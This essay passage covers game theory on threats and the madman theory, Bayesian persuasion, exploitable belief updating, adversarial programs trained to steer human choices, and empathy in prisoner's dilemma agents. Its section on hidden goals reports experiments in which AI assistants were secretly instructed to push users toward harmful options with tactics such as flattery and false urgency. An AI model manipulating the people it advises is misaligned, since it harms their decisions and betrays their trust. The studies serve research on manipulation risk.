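Leaders who threaten war have the same problem as the racketeer, since they would lose far more than they could gain from a nuclear war over a minor dispute. Thomas Schelling and Daniel Ellsberg, who gave a lecture called "The Political Uses of Madness" in 1959, suggested that such threats become more believable if the leader seems mad. Richard Nixon later called this the madman theory.

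*Why Trump's Madman Act Doesn't Work* (Seitz and Talmadge, 2025) describes two ways a madman may differ from an ordinary leader. He may have extreme beliefs that make him care less about costs, or he may be unable to weigh costs at all. The first is an unusual objective and the second an unusual decision rule. In the paper's version of chicken, the driver of the smaller car would suffer more in a crash, so he should swerve. But if he is drunk and doesn't realise this, the other driver has to swerve instead.

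A small doubt about the leader's sanity can be enough to make the other side concede, as with the chain store's reputation for fighting. The madman theory differs from Schelling's "threat that leaves something to chance", in which even a sane leader may lose control of events.

Nixon tried the idea in October 1969, when he raised the alert level of some US nuclear forces to get the Soviet Union to press its ally North Vietnam to negotiate. Bombers carrying thermonuclear weapons flew near the Soviet border for three days, according to INSEAD Knowledge. Seitz and Talmadge write that the Soviets eventually noticed the alert but couldn't tell what it was for, and may have thought Nixon wanted them to back down in a border conflict with China. The alert didn't end the Vietnam War on American terms.

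INSEAD Knowledge gives a more favourable account. Citing Henry Kissinger's recollections, it reports that the administration believed its tactics had opened the way to the arms control agreements of the early 1970s. But the administration was judging its own policy, and the alert wasn't meant to achieve arms control.

A leader may also fail to seem mad. Seitz and Talmadge note that Nikita Khrushchev threatened nuclear war over Berlin in the late 1950s, and that Nixon, then vice president, was impressed by the performance but correctly judged it a bluff. Leaders get their reputations early, and a few wild threats from someone who usually weighs the consequences aren't very convincing.

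### A threat also needs a promise

Even a completely believable threat fails if the target expects to suffer whatever it does. Suppose the shopkeeper thinks the racketeer will burn the shop with probability *m* after a refusal and with probability *r* after a payment. If the demand is *d* and the fire would cost the shopkeeper *L*, refusing costs *mL* on average and paying costs *d* + *rL*. The shopkeeper should pay only if

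$$(m-r)\,L > d.$$

If *d* is 5 and *L* is 50, the chance of a fire has to be at least 10 percentage points higher after a refusal than after a payment.

| How the racketeer seems | Chance of a fire after refusal | Chance of a fire after payment | Expected loss from refusing | Expected loss from paying | Shopkeeper's best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sane | 0% | 0% | 0 | 5 | Refuse |
| Perhaps mad, but keeps its word | 40% | 0% | 20 | 5 | Pay |
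| Perhaps mad, and erratic | 40% | 35% | 20 | 22.5 | Refuse |

The second and third racketeers are equally frightening, but paying the third achieves too little. Someone making threats therefore does best with a reputation for being reckless after a refusal and completely reliable after a concession, which is hard to combine with a reputation for unpredictability. Seitz and Talmadge borrow an example from the political scientist Reid Pauly, in which a police officer tells someone she will shoot unless they stop. That person has good reason to obey, but much less if she adds that she may shoot anyway.

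New demands have the same effect as a broken promise. If the second racketeer could come back for another 5 each month, and a single refusal would end the demands whether or not he carried out his threat, the shopkeeper would do better to refuse at once than to pay more than four times.

### Evidence from leaders and voters

In *Crazy Like a Fox?*, McManus (2019) ran the first large-scale statistical test of the madman theory. She used news reports to measure each leader's reputation for madness, then examined how it related to general deterrence (discouraging other states from starting disputes) and to bargaining once a crisis had begun.

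A leader's reputation for madness made general deterrence worse. In crises, it sometimes hurt and may sometimes have helped. McManus's analysis suggests that it does harm because of a commitment problem, which the erratic racketeer also faces. If a leader might attack whatever others do, they gain little by leaving him alone.

However, news reports may be more likely to call a leader mad if his country is already in frequent disputes, which would make a reputation for madness look worse for deterrence than it is. Experiments avoid this problem because the researcher decides which leader seems mad.

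*Madman or Mad Genius?* (Schwartz 2023) reports five survey experiments that found more support for the theory than most earlier research had. Seeming mad gave a leader limited advantages in bargaining with foreign adversaries, but it also did the leader significant harm at home, which could cancel out those advantages. People answering a survey don't face a real war, so they may respond to threats differently from the governments that receive them. Schwartz's bargaining result is compatible with McManus's mixed findings for crises, and neither study suggests that seeming mad reliably wins concessions.

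### Tariffs and "strategic uncertainty"

In 2025 the Trump administration repeatedly imposed, paused and changed tariffs. In April, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent defended this as what game theorists call "strategic uncertainty", which he explained as not telling the other side where you will end up.

This defence rests on a sound idea, that a negotiator who reveals the worst deal they would accept will probably get that deal. Hiding that limit makes it harder for the other side to find the smallest concession that would be enough. But leaving them unsure whether an agreement will last makes them doubt that any concession would be enough.

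Seitz and Talmadge think US policy suffered from the second kind of uncertainty. At different times, the administration justified its measures against Canada by citing defence spending, fentanyl smuggling and unfair trade, so Canada couldn't tell which concession would satisfy it. Canada had also renegotiated the North American trade agreement at Trump's request in his first term, but he later reopened the new one. The threats had lost credibility too, because Trump withdrew the most extreme tariffs after markets fell in April, which showed that he did care about costs. Some people on Wall Street reportedly began to use the acronym TACO, for "Trump Always Chickens Out".

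The administration did win some concessions, including from the United Kingdom. Seitz and Talmadge attribute these mainly to the size of the US economy and expect unpredictability to work badly against stronger partners such as China and the European Union. Their view is plausible but hard to prove, because nobody can observe what the United States would have won with steady threats. For the same reason, it is hard to prove the claim by the policy's defenders that unpredictability won the concessions.

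### Getting more and losing less

In the phone-sale experiments, the angry buyer was trying to get more than a calm buyer would. If anyone did worse than they would have in a calm negotiation, it was the student selling the phones. The experiments therefore test whether anger wins concessions, but not whether it protects people when someone sets out to exploit them.

An experiment that van Dijk and colleagues published in 2008 came closer to this, because people decided how many chips to offer a partner who seemed angry or happy. When they had little to lose from a rejection, they offered an angry partner fewer chips than a happy one. This would mean that anger fails to protect people whose refusal does the other side little harm. But Skorb and colleagues (2020), in *Many Labs 5*, repeated the experiment in three versions and found an average effect only a ninth of the original size. FORRT's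 entry on the 2008 study, *A social functional approach to emotions in bargaining*, lists two failed replications and one mixed one. Anger may not lower the offers that people in this weak position get, but the evidence doesn't show that it raises them.

McManus's result on general deterrence also bears on exploitation, since it concerns whether other states leave a leader alone. It seems to contradict the theory that anger protects people because cheats avoid them. The difference may lie in what triggers the anger. The earlier cheat gains 10 by cheating a partner and loses 20 if the partner retaliates. If the partner lashes out 60% of the time when cheated and never otherwise, cheating lowers the cheat's expected payoff by 2. A partner who also lashes out half the time when treated fairly is angrier and less predictable, but much easier to exploit. Cheating that partner raises the cheat's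 expected payoff by 8, because treating them fairly only reduces the risk of retaliation from 60% to 50%.

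## Can an agent's beliefs and feelings be used against it?

Anger protects people only if it responds to what others do, which means others can also provoke it. Beliefs have the same weakness. An agent has to respond to evidence to make good decisions, so anyone who controls the evidence has some control over the agent.

### Steering a rational judge

An agent's beliefs can be used against it even if it reasons perfectly. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) describes a prosecutor who wants to convict every defendant and a judge who wants to convict only the guilty. Both know that 30% of defendants are guilty. The judge gets 1 for a correct verdict and 0 for a wrong one, so she convicts if guilt is at least as likely as innocence. The prosecutor chooses which tests to run and which witnesses to question. By law he must report whatever he finds, and the judge knows how he designed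 the investigation.

His best investigation always points to guilt when the defendant is guilty, but it also points to guilt for three out of every seven innocent defendants. The results for 100 defendants are as follows.

| | Guilty | Innocent | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence points to guilt | 30 | 30 | Convict |
| Evidence points to innocence | 0 | 40 | Acquit |

The judge convicts 60 people, although she knows that only 30 are guilty. She makes no mistake in her reasoning. When the evidence points to guilt, the defendant is guilty exactly half the time, so convicting is as good as acquitting. (If she needed a firmer reason to convict, the prosecutor could make the evidence slightly stronger.)

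The only limit Bayes' rule puts on the prosecutor is that the judge's beliefs after the investigation must average out to her belief before it. Here she ends up thinking guilt is 50% likely in six cases out of ten and 0% likely in the other four, which averages to her initial 30%. If she convicts whenever the probability of guilt is at least *t*, he can get at most a fraction 0.3/*t* of defendants convicted.

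The judge reaches the right verdict in 70 of the 100 cases, convicting 30 guilty people and acquitting 40 innocent ones. With no investigation, she would acquit everyone and also be right in 70 cases. So the prosecutor steers her without leaving her any worse off than having no evidence, but he harms the 30 innocent people she convicts. A complete investigation would have let her get all 100 cases right.

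A Bayesian who understands where the evidence comes from can never expect to do worse with it than without it, because she could ignore it and act as she would have anyway.

### Beliefs that move too far

Agents who misread evidence can lose this protection. In *The Perils of Overreaction*, von Beringe and Whitmeyer (2024) imagine a hostile bookmaker who knows how an agent interprets news but not what private news she has received. He offers her one or more bets, and she can refuse them all and get 0.

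Suppose a share price is equally likely to rise or fall. The agent gets good or bad news about it, and the news is right 70% of the time. After good news she should think a rise 70% likely, but she overreacts and thinks it 90% likely. After bad news she thinks it 10% likely instead of 30%. The bookmaker offers a bet that pays her 1 if the price rises and costs her 4 if it falls. If the probability of a rise is *p*, the bet is worth

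$$p - 4(1-p) = 5p - 4.$$

| News | Value of the bet as she sees it | Her decision | True value of the bet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 0.5 | Accept | −0.5 |
| Bad | −3.5 | Refuse | −2.5 |

She gets good news half the time, so she loses an average of 0.25. If the bookmaker multiplies the stakes by 1,000, she loses an average of 250. The bookmaker doesn't need to know what she heard, because she takes the bet only when she has overreacted to good news.

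An agent who underreacts is safe by this standard. Suppose she moves her estimate of the chance of a price rise only to 60% after good news and 40% after bad news. The bookmaker can still get her to make a mistake with a bet that pays 2 if the price falls and costs 1 if it rises. After good news she thinks this bet is worth 0.2, but it is really worth −0.1. However, any bet on a fall that she accepts after good news looks even better to her after bad news, when this one is really worth 1.1. She accepts both times and gains an average of 0.5. A Bayesian would accept only after bad news and gain an average of 0.55, so underreacting reduces her gain but never leaves her worse off than refusing every bet.

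In general, von Beringe and Whitmeyer show that the bookmaker can make the agent's expected loss as large as he likes if any of her possible beliefs lies outside the range of correct ones:

$$\hat{x}_s \notin \operatorname{conv}\{x_1,\dots,x_n\}.$$

Here $\hat{x}_s$ is her belief after the news *s*, the $x_i$ are the beliefs a Bayesian could end up with, and "conv" means the set of all their weighted averages. In the example, this set runs from 30% to 70%. If her belief is outside the set, there is always a bet that looks good to her but bad at every correct belief. The agent is safe if each of her beliefs lies between her starting belief and the correct new one. When there are only two possible pieces of news, she is safe only if this condition holds, so an agent who sometimes mistakes bad news for good is exploitable even if she never becomes too confident.

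Updating at random doesn't help by itself. Suppose that after good news the agent believes 90% half the time and 50% the other half, so her average belief is correct. She still accepts the original bet whenever she believes 90%. Her average loss falls to 0.125, but the bookmaker can make up for this by doubling the stakes. Unlike the fugitive's pursuer, the bookmaker doesn't have to guess, because the agent decides whether to bet after her belief has gone wrong. Random updating is safe if the new belief always stays between the starting belief and the correct one, but so is any fixed rule that does this.

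The loss is unlimited only if the agent will accept the bet at any scale. People who have limited savings or become cautious when the stakes are high would lose less.

Von Beringe and Whitmeyer suggest that people may tend to underreact to evidence because it is safer, though they don't test this. In experiments that state the odds and the reliability of the evidence, people mostly underreact. But surveys find that professional forecasters, households and investors overreact to news.

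People can also overreact to evidence they have good reason to ignore. In their main experiment, Vidal-Perez, Dolan and Moran (2026), in *Disinformation elicits learning biases*, had 204 people choose repeatedly between pairs of slot machines. Three computerised sources reported whether each choice had won. One was always accurate, one was accurate 75% of the time and one 50% of the time, and the participants knew these figures. A report that is right half the time carries no information, so any change of belief in response to it is an overreaction. Participants learned most from the most reliable source, as they should have, but in one of the two experiments they also learned from the 50% source. In both, they learned more from the always accurate source when an unreliable report had come before it. Nobody offered them bets, so the experiments show a weakness but don't measure how much an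 opponent could gain from it.

### Training a program to steer people

A bookmaker needs to know how an agent's beliefs go wrong. Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, show that a program can find people's weaknesses from data on their choices. They used the same method for three tasks:

1. They trained a neural network to predict each person's next choice from their earlier ones, using data from people who had done the task without an adversary. For the first task, these data came from an earlier study.
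2. They trained a second program, the adversary, to steer this simulated person towards a chosen goal. It could practise hundreds of thousands of times, which would be impossible with real people.
3. They tested the adversary on new people, whom they recruited online.

| Task | People whose data trained the model | People tested | The adversary's goal | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing between two squares | 484 | 157 | Make people prefer one square | They chose it 70% of the time |
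| Pressing a key or holding back | 770 | 139 | Cause mistakes | 11.7 mistakes on average, compared with 9.5 in a random order |
| Investing with a partner | 232 | 209 | Earn as much as possible | It earned significantly more than a partner who repaid at random |

In the first task, people chose a square on the left or right of the screen and saw a smiling face, worth one cent, or a sad one. The adversary decided before each choice which squares would pay. It had to assign exactly 25 rewards to each side over the whole task, so it couldn't simply reward the side it wanted people to choose. In simulations, it rewarded this target side often at first, then less often once the simulated person had settled on it. It placed most of the other side's rewards in rounds when the person was unlikely to choose that side and see them.

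Someone who always chose the same square would have earned 25 cents whichever square it was, so people had no good reason for the preference they developed. That preference is clear evidence of manipulation but weaker evidence of exploitation, because Dezfouli and colleagues mainly measured which square people chose, not whether they earned less than they would have otherwise.

The adversary's success depended on whether it had been trained against the kind of learner it faced. An adversary trained against Q-learning, a standard learning algorithm, got that algorithm to choose the target option 73% of the time, but got the model of human choice to do so only 58% of the time. The adversary trained on human data reached 55% against Q-learning.

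The second task had 350 rounds. In 90% of them, people had to press the space bar when they saw a shape, and in the rest they had to avoid pressing it. The adversary could change only the order of the rounds, and it couldn't see how each person was doing. It put more of the rare rounds near the end, when people were more likely to make mistakes, but spread them out enough to keep people from becoming alert. This caused about 23% more mistakes.

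The third task was a ten-round trust game. In each round, the investor received 20 units and decided how many to invest. The experimenters tripled the investment and gave it to the adversary, which chose how much to repay. The adversary repaid generously at first, especially if the investor had invested little, then sharply cut its repayments and returned nothing in the last round. Investors can guarantee themselves 20 units a round by keeping everything, but they can also gain from investing. The adversary's higher earnings therefore don't prove that investors fell below this security level.

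Dezfouli and colleagues used the same method to train another adversary to make the two players' total earnings as equal as possible, and tested it on 155 people. If someone invested 10 of their 20 units, for example, it repaid about 10 of the resulting 30, leaving each player with about 20. The final gap in earnings was smaller than with either the random partner or the profit-seeking adversary.

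### Assistants with a hidden goal

Conversation gives a program more ways to influence people than rewards and repayments do. In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) ran a randomised experiment with 233 people who asked an AI assistant for advice on imaginary problems. Some chose products such as a fitness tracker, and others chose how to handle personal difficulties such as a conflict with a close friend. Each problem had one good option and three harmful ones. Participants rated the options before and after a conversation of at least ten turns.

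All the assistants ran on GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024. A neutral assistant tried to help. A manipulative one had secret instructions to promote a particular harmful option, and another had the same instructions plus a list of psychological tactics, such as flattery, false urgency and guilt.

| Assistant | Products: shifted to a harmful option | Products: shifted towards the best option | Personal problems: shifted to a harmful option | Personal problems: shifted towards the best option |
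|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 28.3% | 31.7% | 12.8% | 28.2% |
| Hidden goal | 61.4% | 5.3% | 42.3% | 11.7% |
| Hidden goal and tactics | 59.6% | 4.4% | 41.5% | 13.0% |

Giving the assistant a hidden goal roughly doubled the rate of harmful shifts for products and more than tripled it for personal problems. Adding the list of tactics did not significantly change these rates. Most participants still found the manipulative assistants helpful. For products, 13% of participants mentioned signs of an ulterior motive when the assistant had only a hidden goal, compared with 29% when it also had the tactics.

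The figures for harmful shifts include people who moved from one harmful option to another, so they don't show how many people gave up a good choice. Participants also had nothing of their own at stake, and someone who rates an imaginary fitness tracker highly after a chat might be more careful with real money.

Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, address some of these problems in a much larger set of experiments at Google DeepMind. This was a new test, not a replication. They had 10,101 people in the United States, the United Kingdom and India discuss public policy, finance or health with Gemini 3 Pro, or read information cards. The cards were also one-sided, which makes them a fairer comparison than a neutral assistant would be. Afterwards, participants could commit to real actions, including spending money.

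The model changed people's beliefs and behaviour, but the effects varied by topic and country. Using manipulative tactics more often didn't consistently make the model more successful, which fits the earlier finding that the list of tactics added little. However, Akbulut and colleagues counted any change of mind as a success, even if a sound argument had caused it. The results therefore show that a model with a hidden goal can influence people, but not how much of that influence bypassed their judgement.

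### Using feelings against people

Anger, fear and guilt can each make someone accept a worse result, and another person can profit by causing the feeling at the right moment.

- **Anger.** A seller has offers of $300,000 and $290,000 for a house. The lower bidder tells the seller that the higher bidder has been mocking the place. If the seller angrily rejects the higher offer, the lower bidder gets the house and the seller loses $10,000. The temper that deters low offers has let a rival sabotage a good one.
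- **Fear.** Suppose there is a 20% chance that the racketeer will burn the shop after a refusal and none if the shopkeeper pays. The shop is worth 50, so a calm shopkeeper will pay up to 10. If fear makes the loss feel twice as bad, the shopkeeper will pay up to 20, which is 10 more than the threat is worth in money.
- **Guilt.** In the prisoner's dilemma, the player whose guilt about betraying a cooperator is like losing 3 will cooperate if a partner convincingly promises to do the same. The partner can then defect and get 5, leaving the player with 0, which is below the security level of 1.

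Some of the bargaining experiments described earlier fit this pattern. Students gave up more to an angry buyer, and people who were more aroused were less likely to think ahead. In Sabour and colleagues' experiment, the assistant with the list of tactics mostly relied on pleasant feelings. When it discussed personal problems, 46% of its replies associated the harmful option with happiness or other emotional rewards, and only 5% tried to make the person feel guilty. But it did no better than the assistant without the list, so the experiment doesn't show that appeals to emotion changed people's minds.

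### A fixed feeling is a fixed objective

A feeling that never changes can be as easy to plan around as a desire for money. Suppose the judge in the prosecutor example feels nine times worse about convicting an innocent person than about acquitting a guilty one. She convicts only if the probability of guilt is at least 90%. The prosecutor responds with a more accurate investigation, which leads the judge to convict all 30 guilty defendants and about 3.3 innocent ones.

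Her aversion works like a commitment to a higher standard of proof, and it raises the share of correct verdicts from 70% to about 97%. But by her own objective, she is still no better off than with no evidence. With no evidence, she would acquit everyone, which means 30 wrongful acquittals per 100 cases. With the prosecutor's evidence, she makes about 3.3 wrongful convictions, each of which feels nine times as bad, so her total loss is the same. The prosecutor still gets more convictions than he would by revealing everything.

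The prosecutor does need to know how strong the judge's aversion is. If he thinks she weighs both errors equally and runs his original investigation, she will never be more than 50% sure of guilt and will acquit everyone. Robertson likewise finds that a prosecutor can benefit from persuading even an extremely loss-averse judge, provided he doesn't underestimate her loss aversion.

Caring about others can leave an agent much more exposed. Albarracin, Pae and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Modeling in Active Inference Agents for Perspective-Taking and Alignment*, simulated agents in a repeated prisoner's dilemma with the usual payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. (Active inference is a theory of perception and action from neuroscience.) Each agent predicts its partner's next move and gives the partner's payoff a fixed weight *λ*:

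$$U = (1-\lambda)\times\text{own payoff} + \lambda\times\text{partner's payoff}.$$

The table shows what each action is worth to such an agent if it considers only the current round.

| Partner's move | Value of cooperating | Value of defecting | Agent prefers to cooperate if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3 | 5(1 − *λ*) | *λ* is above 0.4 |
| Defect | 5*λ* | 1 | *λ* is above 0.2 |

An agent needs less empathy to cooperate with a defector than with a cooperator. Cooperating with a defector lowers the agent's payoff by 1 and raises the defector's by 4, while cooperating with a cooperator lowers the agent's payoff by 2 and raises the cooperator's by 3.

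When two agents with a weight of 0.6 met, both cooperated in 95% of rounds, whereas two self-interested agents always defected. But against a partner that always defected, an agent with this weight earned 0.00 per round over 100 rounds, and the defector earned 5.00. The agent predicted the defections almost perfectly and cooperated anyway. It could have earned about 100 points in total by defecting.

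The agent did well by its own objective, since cooperating with the defector was worth 0.6 × 5 = 3 to it and defecting would have been worth only 1. But it was exploited in material payoff, and better predictions couldn't protect it because they didn't change what it valued. A self-interested partner who knows the 0.6 weight will defect in every round, since the agent cooperates regardless. The agent's empathy gives the other player no reason to change in a way that helps the agent, unlike the objective of the firm that likes selling.

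### Making empathy conditional

Albarracin and colleagues suggest letting an agent adjust its empathy according to how much the partner seems to care about it, but they haven't implemented this. A simpler rule would set the agent's weight at 0.6, drop it to 0 after the partner defects a certain number of times in a row, and return it to 0.6 once the partner cooperates. The table shows the long-run averages if the partner knows this rule and maximizes its own payoff.

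| Empathy drops to 0 after | Partner's best pattern | Partner's average | Agent's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | Always defect | 5 | 0 |
| 1 defection | Always cooperate | 3 | 3 |
| 2 defections in a row | Defect every other round | 4 | 1.5 |
| 3 defections in a row | Defect in two rounds out of three | 4.33 | 1 |

With the strictest rule, the agent behaves like tit for tat, and its partner does best by cooperating. In a similar case in the simulations, agents with a weight of 0.3 played a tit-for-tat partner. They cooperated in 47% of rounds when they considered only the current round, and in 95% when they looked two rounds ahead. Planning ahead made little difference against the other fixed strategies, whose behaviour barely depended on what the agent did.

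The strict rule handles mistakes badly. If two agents both use it and one defects by accident, they will take turns defecting and average 2.5 each instead of 3. An agent that waits for two defections in a row will keep cooperating after a single accident, but a partner who knows this can defect every other round without losing the agent's sympathy.

A conditional weight is still part of a rule that an opponent can learn. A partner facing the strict rule can cooperate until the last round and then defect. If the agent's empathy depends on how much the partner seems to care, the partner can pretend to care, like the attacker who hid which target he valued more. In Dezfouli and colleagues' trust game, the investors' behavior was already conditional, because they generally invested more after a generous repayment. The adversary exploited this by repaying well early on and keeping everything at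 the end.
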